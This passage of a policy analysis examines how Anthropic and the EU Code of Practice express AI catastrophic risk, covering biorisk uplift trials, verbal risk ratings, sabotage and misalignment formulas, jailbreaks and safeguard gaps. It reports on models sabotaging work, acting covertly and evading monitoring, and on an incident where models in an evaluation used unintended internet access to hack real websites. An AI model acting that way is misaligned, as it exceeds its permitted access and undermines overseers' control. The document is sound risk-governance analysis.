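Anthropic did not treat the figure as a strict rule. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8×, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but the company thought the result was close enough that it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability. It released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model with an uplift of 1.70×, without them.

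The measurement was also imprecise. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on both the 25% and the 63%. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3× (50% divided by 38%) or as high as 6.3× (76% divided by 12%), a range that contains both cutoffs. If the margins describe the spread among participants, the averages are more precise than this range suggests, but the groups were small.

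Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out a further problem, which is that five times the internet group's baseline score of 25% is 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could have reached the level of "significant additional risk" in this trial, however dangerous it was. If the internet group had scored 10% instead, the threshold would have been 50%, which is achievable.

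Anthropic later ran a harder trial, in which experts with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. The table compares the cutoffs and results from three system cards.

| Model | Task | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant additional risk | 2.53× |
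| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Virus protocol | More than 2×, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, is an important signal | 1.97×; 5.8 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Virus protocol | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 failures |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer linked the multiple to acceptable risk and treated passing 2× only as "an important signal of increasing model capabilities". The model's users averaged about 67%, one percentage point short of 2×. Anthropic called the cutoffs highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and it warned that it might change them.

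For the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic set the cutoff at 1.8 failures, with no multiple. It considered this number more representative of the obstacles people meet when they carry out a complex protocol in a laboratory. A model now has to be more helpful to reach the cutoff. The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, because its users had too many failures to meet the old cutoff either.

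Anthropic's more recent biological thresholds are written as descriptions rather than numbers. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described that threshold as the ability to functionally replace the rare expert talent that such weapons require.

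### From uplift to likelihood

A numeric limit on uplift would restrict the likelihood of an attack only if the developer knew how the two were related. This is hard to know, partly because a better written plan may not lead to more success in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the company's written trials "imperfect proxies" for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill.

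*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this question. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of mid-2025. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

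Tests on a computer give much larger multiples. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16×, which is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the accuracy rates is about 3.4. A developer that set a maximum uplift would therefore have to specify both the task and how to calculate the uplift.

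Laboratory trials do not settle the matter either. Ho and Berg note that such trials may overstate uplift, because the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it, because a real attacker may have more time and determination. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues are also more than a year old.

Even a perfect measure of real-world uplift would only describe a relative change. To estimate the likelihood of harm, a developer also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed without AI. Suppose that a model makes every attempt at a biological attack 2.8 times as likely to succeed. If one group tries each year and would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the model adds about one successful attack every 5,600 years. If 20 groups try each year and each would otherwise have a 1 in 100 chance, it adds about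 one every three years. The model might also encourage people to try who otherwise would not have, and an uplift trial cannot measure that because the organisers recruit the participants. To calculate an expected loss, the developer would also need to know how much harm each successful attack would do.

Anthropic had to assume something about these quantities, at least implicitly, to conclude that 2.8× was acceptable. It wrote in the Opus 4 card that its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on "a probabilistic model". If it used such a model to set the cutoff, it must also have had an acceptable level of risk in mind, whether or not anyone wrote it down as a number. But Ho and Berg could not tell where the cutoffs came from, and an outsider cannot calculate a probability from 2.8× without the model's inputs. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that its staff were still debating how large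 the risk was and whether they could meaningfully estimate it.

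## Do developers' risk reports put a number on the risk?

Anthropic says on its policy page that its risk reports, which assess the risk that remains after safeguards, "quantify risk". The reports contain many measurements, including test scores, staff surveys and the share of internal use that automatic monitors check. But they give their conclusion about each risk in words rather than as a number. In five reports published between October 2025 and August 2026, the conclusion was always some version of "very low" or "low".

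| Report | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot (October 2025) | Misaligned actions | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Sabotage by the model | Very low but not negligible |
| Company-wide (February 2026) | Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| | Automated research | Very low |
| | Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (revised in August) |
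| | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Misaligned actions | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Company-wide (August 2026) | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| | Automated research | Low, with less confidence than before |
| | Known chemical and biological weapons | Low |
| | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Unchanged |

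Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the pilot as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later face under its policy. They assessed the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Their analysis centred on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) found that it also held for Opus 4.1, but not for Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

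Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published on February 10, 2026, reached almost the same verdict. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company had promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that a model had reached one of its capability thresholds without assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The new report gives more than fifty pages of reasoning, but states its conclusion in words rather than as a number.

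### Four risks and no probabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the rewritten policy, covered the whole company and added three risks to the existing one, sabotage. The first is that AI, by automating research, speeds up technology so much that it upsets the global balance of power or leads to a loss of human control. The second is that individuals or small groups use AI to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. The third is that better-resourced teams use it to create novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19.

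For each risk, Anthropic wrote a paragraph under the heading "Likelihood of impact". None of the four paragraphs contains a probability.

The paragraph on sabotage describes two hypothetical situations. Serious sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models could not do complex technical work reliably and people closely reviewed what they did. It would be "highly plausible" if models worked like senior technical staff with very little oversight. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhere in between. Anthropic was using it widely, with and without human operators, and found it highly capable but not fully reliable at tasks that take a specialist hours. The two examples therefore place the likelihood of sabotage by this model only somewhere between "very unlikely" and "highly plausible".

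Anthropic wrote that the probabilities for automated research were difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A group whose members disagree can still publish the range of their estimates, but Anthropic wrote only that the impact was "at least plausible" once AI could automate nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the company started from the historical record of attacks. Terrorists have used such weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties. According to preliminary analysis, AI "could materially increase the likelihood" of such attacks, although the methods for assessing this are very uncertain.

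The paragraph on novel weapons comes closest to a calculation. A catastrophe would require a well-resourced team to try to develop an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step unlikely but plausible, and the whole sequence "highly unlikely". If each step had a 1 in 10 chance once the earlier steps had happened, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Anthropic's wording fits both totals, although they differ by a factor of 1,000.

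Novel weapons nevertheless received the highest of the four ratings, "low". Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give substantial help with them, but the company had not worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most. The rating probably reflects this gap in its analysis as well as the estimated danger.

Anthropic doesn't apply its labels consistently, either. In the section on automated research, it first calls the risk "low for the time being" and two pages later "very low", on the same evidence. Its overall conclusion calls all four risks "low". These labels are compatible if "very low" is a kind of "low", but then readers can't tell which level Anthropic means by "low".

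In each of the four categories, the company also uses the same phrase to rate two different quantities: the marginal risk its own models add to the risk from other developers, and the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If five developers each brought an independent 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe, the marginal risk from any one of them would be about 0.2%, and the industry's total would be about 1%. Both might be "very low", but a numeric report would need a separate figure for each.

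For sabotage, Anthropic rated eight pathways to harm by "frequency" (high, moderate, low or varied), meaning how often the model would have to misbehave for the harm to occur. This is almost the reverse of a likelihood, because a pathway that requires frequent misbehaviour is usually harder to complete. The company also graded the factors that reduce each risk as weak, moderate or strong, but gave no probability for any pathway and no rule for combining the grades.

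### A 50% increase in an unstated probability

One footnote in the February report does put a figure on an increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it prioritizes forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of the other catastrophes it describes, and gives a proportional rise of 50% or more as an example. The same example appears in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

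A proportional rise of 50% takes a probability from 2% to 3%, or from 20% to 30%. Anthropic does not give the starting point, so readers cannot tell from the footnote how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is. The figure also describes the effect of sabotage that has already succeeded, not the chance that sabotage will happen. This makes it similar to a severity anchor, except that the harm is a change in probability.

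A companion footnote draws out what this means for expected loss. Let p be the probability of the other catastrophes and H the harm they would do, so that their expected harm is pH. If sabotage raises p by half, it adds 0.5pH, which is why Anthropic calls the expected harm from sabotage about half as big as the expected harm from the other risks. But this assumes that the sabotage takes place. If it has only a probability s of taking place, the addition is

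s × 0.5pH.

If p is 2%, sabotage would add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe when s is 1%, and 0.5 points when s is 50%. Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible" must therefore depend on s, but Anthropic gives no figure for it.

Anthropic uses the 50% figure to identify which threats are serious enough to study first, so it is not a limit either. The description would cover a model with a one in a million chance of causing such sabotage as well as a model with an even chance, and the footnote does not require Anthropic to hold back either one.

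### Other figures in the February report

The only figure for how often something goes wrong concerns jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of questions. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. By February 2026 it knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones it found privately. It concluded that publicly known universal jailbreaks were "rare".

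Anthropic first gave a number for how often it expected one safeguard to fail, then replaced it with a word after several months of evidence. That forecast is an input to an estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe, but it leaves out how many people would exploit the failure and how many of them would succeed. The forecast was also not a ceiling. Anthropic thought that if jailbreaks turned out to be far more common, it would very likely notice and "consider costly remediations".

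Anthropic gave more figures for severity than for likelihood. To show how much damage a pathogen can do, it cited a United Nations estimate of nearly $8.5 trillion in output lost to COVID-19 over two years, and another source's estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths. Calculating an expected loss also requires a likelihood. For a hypothetical pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year if "very low" means that Anthropic's models add a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, but only $10 million a year if it means 1 in a million. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and removes the whole risk would be well worth the money in the first case and hard to justify in the second.

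In an appendix on how it chooses its priorities, the company says it sometimes makes "rough estimates" of expected damages (its term for expected loss) and at other times reasons informally. The ratings do not include those estimates.

Anthropic set a numeric threshold for automated research, and Opus 4.6 crossed it. A score below 0.6 on a set of internal research tasks would have been evidence that the model could not match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for such a researcher within three months, and none of them thought so. This answer was important to the argument, but it shows only that nobody put the probability above 50%, and their estimates could all have been 1% or 49%. The question was also about whether the model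 could do a job, which is several steps away from whether a catastrophe would follow.

METR (2026) reviewed this section with access to unpublished material and did not think it adequately supported the rating of "very low". METR had significant objections to the rigour of the overall argument and to how Anthropic interpreted its evidence on the use of the model. It reached the same conclusion in an updated review. METR's criticism of the argument does not show that the risk is high. The wording of the rating limited how precise the criticism could be. If Anthropic had written "below 0.1% a year", a reviewer could have asked whether the evidence supported 0.1% or only 1%.

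METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 also gave its verdicts in words rather than probabilities. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, it cited the model's cyber abilities, not the probability of a catastrophe (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

After rating the four risks, Anthropic concluded in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", the judgment that matters most under its policy. The benefits it listed included discounts for nonprofits, safety techniques that other developers can adopt, and advice to policymakers. It did not measure benefits and risks in a common unit. It also left out of the ratings the risk that its progress might help other companies build dangerous models sooner. Anthropic called this effect "inherently difficult to quantify" and a meaningful caveat to its conclusions.

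In one passage, the choice between "low" and "very low" does seem to affect what risk Anthropic will accept. Stricter safeguards against novel weapons could also block useful research in the life sciences. Anthropic was not sure that any way of reducing the risk from such weapons to "very low levels" would be worth the harm to society. It was therefore willing to consider accepting a "low" risk, but it is unclear how much more risk that would involve.

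### "Very low, but higher than for previous models"

Anthropic's April 7, 2026 update covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model released only to selected customers. Anthropic thought it was the best-aligned model it had released, and the company had improved its monitoring. But the model was better at getting around restrictions, and Anthropic's staff let it work more independently. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

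The method has a simple mathematical form, although Anthropic describes it in words. To cause harm, a model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed:

probability of harm = probability of an attempt × probability that an attempt succeeds.

Anthropic separately assessed whether the model would make the attempt, using evidence about its behaviour, and whether the attempt would succeed, using evidence about monitoring and security. It then rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

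This rating gives the direction of change but not its size. If "very low" covers everything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk could have risen by a tenth or by a factor of 100 and still be "very low". Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards "to keep risks low", so it evidently thought the trend mattered.

### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic's second company-wide report, published on August 14, covers the period up to July 15. It includes a new internal model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four ratings rose, but neither went above "low".

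Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which was called sabotage in February, from "very low" to "low". Its argument had led to a rating of "very low" for the covered risk, but it chose "low" out of "an abundance of caution" because it had become less certain. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reasoning in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and gives a reason to doubt Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to do a large review of past tests.

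The rating may have risen by more than it appears, because Anthropic had narrowed what it counted as sabotage. In February, sabotage could include innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April update left out "honest mistakes", and so, by Mowshowitz's account, did the August report. The August rating of "low" therefore covers fewer kinds of failure than the February rating of "very low but not negligible". Numbers alone would not have solved this problem, since two probabilities are comparable only if they refer to the same event.

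The other rise corrected an earlier rating. Anthropic protects its more capable models with classifiers, separate programs that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced them, until April 2026. The company did not know this when it rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" in February. In August it disclosed the gap and retroactively raised that rating.

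According to a footnote in February's report, if the classifiers were down and a model answered harmful questions, Anthropic would treat the period as similar to, but worse than, one in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare. But the contractors' chats lacked this protection every day for eleven months, compared with the one day in five to ten that Anthropic had allowed for jailbreaks. How much this gap added to the total risk depends on who the contractors were and what they asked. The change in wording does not show whether Anthropic thinks the gap raised the risk by a few per cent or many times over.

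The rating for automated research is harder to compare over time. The blog post describes it as "staying" at "low", but February's table had it at "very low". Anthropic had used both terms for it in February, so the rating can be read as either unchanged or raised. The company's confidence clearly fell. Axios reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic also said that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic therefore had a numeric benchmark for the speed of research but not for the chance that faster research would end in catastrophe.

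### An expected loss in words

For misalignment, the August report contains something that the earlier ones lacked, which is an explicit formula for risk. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. For the eight pathways that it examined, it divides the risk into three types of misalignment. Known misalignment is a kind that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would show up across a broad range of situations, and unknown context-dependent misalignment only in narrow ones. The risk from each type is

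probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated.

The three results add up to what Anthropic calls covered risk. This total excludes harm by routes outside the eight pathways and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment.

This is an expected loss. Anthropic entered words rather than figures, so it had no numerical estimate to compare with a limit. The table takes those words from the claims that Mowshowitz quotes.

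| Type of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with the harm | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

Ratings such as "low" cannot be multiplied without a rule for converting them to numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that "low" means 1% to 10%, and that expected harm, which is an amount and not a probability, is expressed as a percentage of the harm from some reference catastrophe. If known misalignment is treated as certain to occur, and both the expected harm and the unmitigated share are "low", their product ranges from 0.01% (1% × 1%) to 1% (10% × 10%). Each rating spans a factor of 10, and the product spans a factor of 100. With a third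 "low" rating, the product would range from 0.0001% to 0.1%, a factor of 1,000.

The formula doesn't determine whether the result should be labelled "very low", so somebody has to decide. In this example, 0.01% is far below the band for "low", but 1% is inside it.

A total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total had to be at least "low" even if the covered risk was "very low". On that reading, the August rating would have followed from the company's own claims without any extra caution. Several "low" risks can also add up to more than "low". If five risks were each 4% of the reference catastrophe, their sum would be 20%, twice the upper end of the "low" band.

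The factors are also connected. Many of Anthropic's claims rest on the premise that its current models have little ability to act covertly, and the company acknowledges that several would fail if this premise did. Suppose that the premise has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, two of the factors are 1% each, and if it is false, they are 50% each. The average value of each factor is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%,

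and multiplying the two averages gives about 0.35%. But the correct expected product is

0.9 × (1% × 1%) + 0.1 × (50% × 50%) ≈ 2.5%,

which is about seven times as large. Most of the risk comes from the unlikely case in which the premise is wrong and both factors are high together. An assessor who labels each factor separately, and then judges the combination by its labels, can easily miss this.

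Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but does not know how anyone would add up the harm in practice. The breakdown is still useful because it lets a critic identify the exact step that seems wrong. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from pervasive misalignment that it had failed to detect, since a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it has not noticed. If "somewhat likely" means that 40% of the harm is not mitigated, and the true share is 80%, that part of the risk doubles. Whether the overall rating should change depends on how large that part was originally, and Anthropic describes its probability only as "very unlikely".

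## Does the EU Code of Practice require a numeric limit?

The EU's Code of Practice does not require a numeric limit. Developers that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of the harm their most advanced models could do, and they may release a model only if the risk is acceptable. But they can give the probability as a word such as "unlikely", and they choose the acceptable level themselves. The drafters came closer to a common limit in December 2024, when they wanted developers to follow official guidance on which level of risk is unacceptable. They later dropped that passage, and the EU does not appear to have issued any such guidance since.

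### What the Code adds to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as safety engineers do, but it sets no limit on either. Article 55 requires companies to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as risks to public health or security. By default, a model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. This threshold measures the computing power used in training, not the likelihood that the model will cause harm.

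Article 56 provides for a code that turns such duties into working rules, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and seven colleagues completed the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which deals with systemic risk. The European Commission had appointed them as independent experts, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. One of the nine, Markus Anderljung, co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which offers templates for numeric limits, so at least one drafter knew the idea well.

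Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. The Code still informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

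### Estimating the risk

For each systemic risk, a signatory first writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then gathers evidence, such as model tests and expert interviews, and builds a risk model from the scenarios. Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art" modelling methods but does not require a probability for each step of a scenario.

Measure 3.4 then requires the signatory to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the drafters give three examples:

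- a single label, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a pair of labels, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact
- a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros

They give no example of a semi-quantitative estimate, but a common type is a numbered scale like NVIDIA's.

The Code uses "probability" more loosely than ISO 31073 does, since it counts "unlikely" as a probability. The word alone therefore doesn't imply a duty to give figures.

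A signatory that chooses the numeric format still has a lot of freedom in how it states its estimate. If it estimates a 1–5% chance of €1–10 billion in damage, the expected loss could be anywhere from €10 million (1% of €1 billion) to €500 million (5% of €10 billion). Measure 3.4 also doesn't specify what period the probability should cover. If the 1–5% applies to each year separately and the model stays in use for three years, the chance of at least one such event is about 3–14%. Even a precise estimate doesn't set a limit on the risk.

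The Code requires methods for estimating risk to be at least "state-of-the-art", which is the best argument that it might require numbers. If leading developers began to estimate the risk of cyberattacks in percentages, a regulator could object to a competitor that only rated the risk "moderate". But the same measure lists "moderate" as an acceptable form of estimate, so the regulator would have a better case if it objected to careless reasoning behind the rating.

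Even an estimate in words goes further than what many companies did before. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, these companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds and did not estimate the actual risk. A signatory must consider both and explain its estimates to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report it files before releasing a model must include the estimates, the results of its risk modelling, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards.

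### What makes a risk acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to set risk acceptance criteria and justify them. For most purposes these are risk tiers, which must be defined "in terms of model capabilities", be measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Tiers may also take into account the model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, or estimates of risk. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the signatory can use other criteria, unless the Code lists that risk by name.

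A company therefore cannot rely only on a numeric likelihood limit for those named risks. To cap the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 1%, it would have to attach the cap to a tier based on ability or add it as a further criterion. But it can define all its tiers by ability and leave likelihood out of them.

A tier can be "measurable" without setting a limit on likelihood. For example, a tier could begin when a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Like any capability threshold, this does not specify how likely an attack would be.

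Capability tiers alone are still not quite enough to comply. The signatory has to estimate each risk separately and take the estimate into account when it applies the tiers. It also has to justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It probably cannot do this without making some claim about likelihood. If it treats every model below the 60% tier as acceptable, for example, it has to explain why such models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although it may make that whole argument in words rather than numbers.

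Overall risk is harder to judge without figures. If five independent risks each have a 1% yearly chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens in a given year is about 4.9%. But the second tier for cyberattacks cannot be combined arithmetically with the first tier for biological weapons, and the Code does not provide a rule for combining them.

A signatory must also build in a safety margin, because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out its full abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. For example, a company that believed a model became dangerous once it could complete 60% of its hacking tasks might act at 50%. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and a ten-point margin on a test has no fixed relation to the probability of harm.

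CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk. It sees timing as the main protection, because a company that has to set its criteria in advance cannot loosen them just before a release. This is partly right, but the Code allows a signatory to revise its framework as long as it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. A company could therefore still change a tier shortly before a release, but it would have to document the change.

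### The decision to proceed

The firmest part of the Code is Measure 4.2, under which a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the signatory must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

This rule commits any company that signs the Code to a promise much like the one Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026, to keep risks "below acceptable levels." It is unclear whether Anthropic's current test would satisfy the Code. The company asks whether the benefits of its work justify the risks, and Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits or rule out considering them. A company that counted benefits would still have to show how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, which is different from showing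 that the risk is worthwhile.

Because the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable, Measure 4.2 mainly prohibits releases that a company itself considers too dangerous. The Code also exempts a model from its measures against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption can therefore cover more models when a competitor releases a stronger downloadable model.

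### How the drafts changed

Three published drafts preceded the final text. None contained a maximum probability, but the early ones handled likelihood and acceptable risk differently. The table compares the drafts of November and December 2024 with the final text.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Identify the probability of harm through each pathway | Estimate the level of risk, in numbers or words | Estimate probability and severity, in numbers or words |
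| Basis of the tiers | Severity of dangerous abilities, tendencies and other sources of risk | Abilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, type of use or a mixture | Abilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition |
| Required tier | One that is "intolerable" without safeguards | One that is unacceptable, possibly only without safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
| Comparison across companies | No common scale | A fixed, comparable scale "where possible" | No common scale |
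| Benefits | A cost-benefit analysis can support going ahead | Companies may weigh them | Not mentioned in the acceptance criteria |

The November 2024 draft asked companies to identify the pathways to each harm "as well as the probability of such risks materialising through those pathways". This is the most direct request for probabilities in the three versions, though it didn't specify a format. The draft left the tiers open, asking readers what they should be, whether a standard was forming, and whether the term "tiers of severity" would cause confusion, since risk also depends on probability.

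Under that draft, companies were also to keep risks below an intolerable level and then describe how they would reduce them further. The acceptance rules in the final text require only that the risk be acceptable. However, the November draft would have let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to resume a release that it would otherwise have stopped, and the final text doesn't allow this.

The December 2024 draft came closest to setting a shared limit. It let companies define their risk tiers by "expected harm" and required them to set, for every identified risk, a tier at which they would consider the risk unacceptable. It also required them to place their tiers on a comparable scale where possible and to follow any AI Office guidance, including on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk". If that wording had taken effect, the AI Office could have published a figure, such as a 0.1% yearly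 chance of 1,000 deaths, and expected every signatory to adopt it.

The only percentages attached to the tiers in that draft were targets for documentation. One indicator was the share of identified risks for which an unacceptable tier had been defined, with a target of 100%. A company could have met that target by defining every tier in words rather than numbers. The final text contains none of these indicators.

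In December the drafters said that they wanted to follow existing risk management standards without prescribing "an overly fixed process". They also removed a rule that the safety report a company gave the AI Office had to be the same one it used for its own decisions. They explained that some respondents had found the rule too onerous, and that it could lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff researched systemic risks. The same worry could apply to a written estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, because a company's lawyers might not want one to exist.

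The third draft followed on March 11, 2025. It required companies to include "detailed systemic risk acceptance criteria" in their frameworks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on third draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code*. The legal information service Lexis+ describes acceptable and unacceptable tiers, with companies setting the criteria. Neither description mentions a numeric ceiling.

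Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* commentary, from a company that hosts openly available models, welcomed the March draft's section on acceptance criteria because it made release decisions more transparent. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the draft "overly complex, inflexible" and said that some went beyond the AI Act. Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected instead that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, addressed to the responsible Commission vice-president. Their objection concerned which risks a company had to assess, rather than how much of any risk it could accept.

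Between March and July the drafters reduced the safety commitments from 16, by the European Commission's count, to 10. By then they had also settled who would choose the acceptable level. Compared with the December 2024 draft, the final text is stricter about measurable tiers, but it no longer requires an explicitly unacceptable tier or a comparable scale, and it does not mention guidance on the unacceptable level. A company whose model reaches its highest tier must define a higher one, but it does not have to treat any tier as a permanent stopping point.

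### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On August 24, the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

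These powers are harder to use when a company's limit is vague. Suppose a company sets a yearly limit of 1% in its framework and then estimates the risk at 3%. The AI Office could use the company's own documents to show that the company should not have released the model. If the limit were "low" and the estimate "low to moderate", the Office would first have to establish what those words mean.

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions over which it has little power, because companies partly decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Lena adds that nobody makes them disclose that these are choices. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must describe and justify their acceptance criteria to the Office, but the objection holds for the level of risk they accept. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices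 visible without telling companies how to make them, so it would not lead to a common limit either.

GovAI found a similar problem with biological risks. Companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report these risks, and their different methods, baselines and formats make the results hard to compare. A shared numeric limit would be of little use until those differences were smaller. If one company counted only attacks by novices and another counted all attacks, the same 1% limit would allow different amounts of risk.

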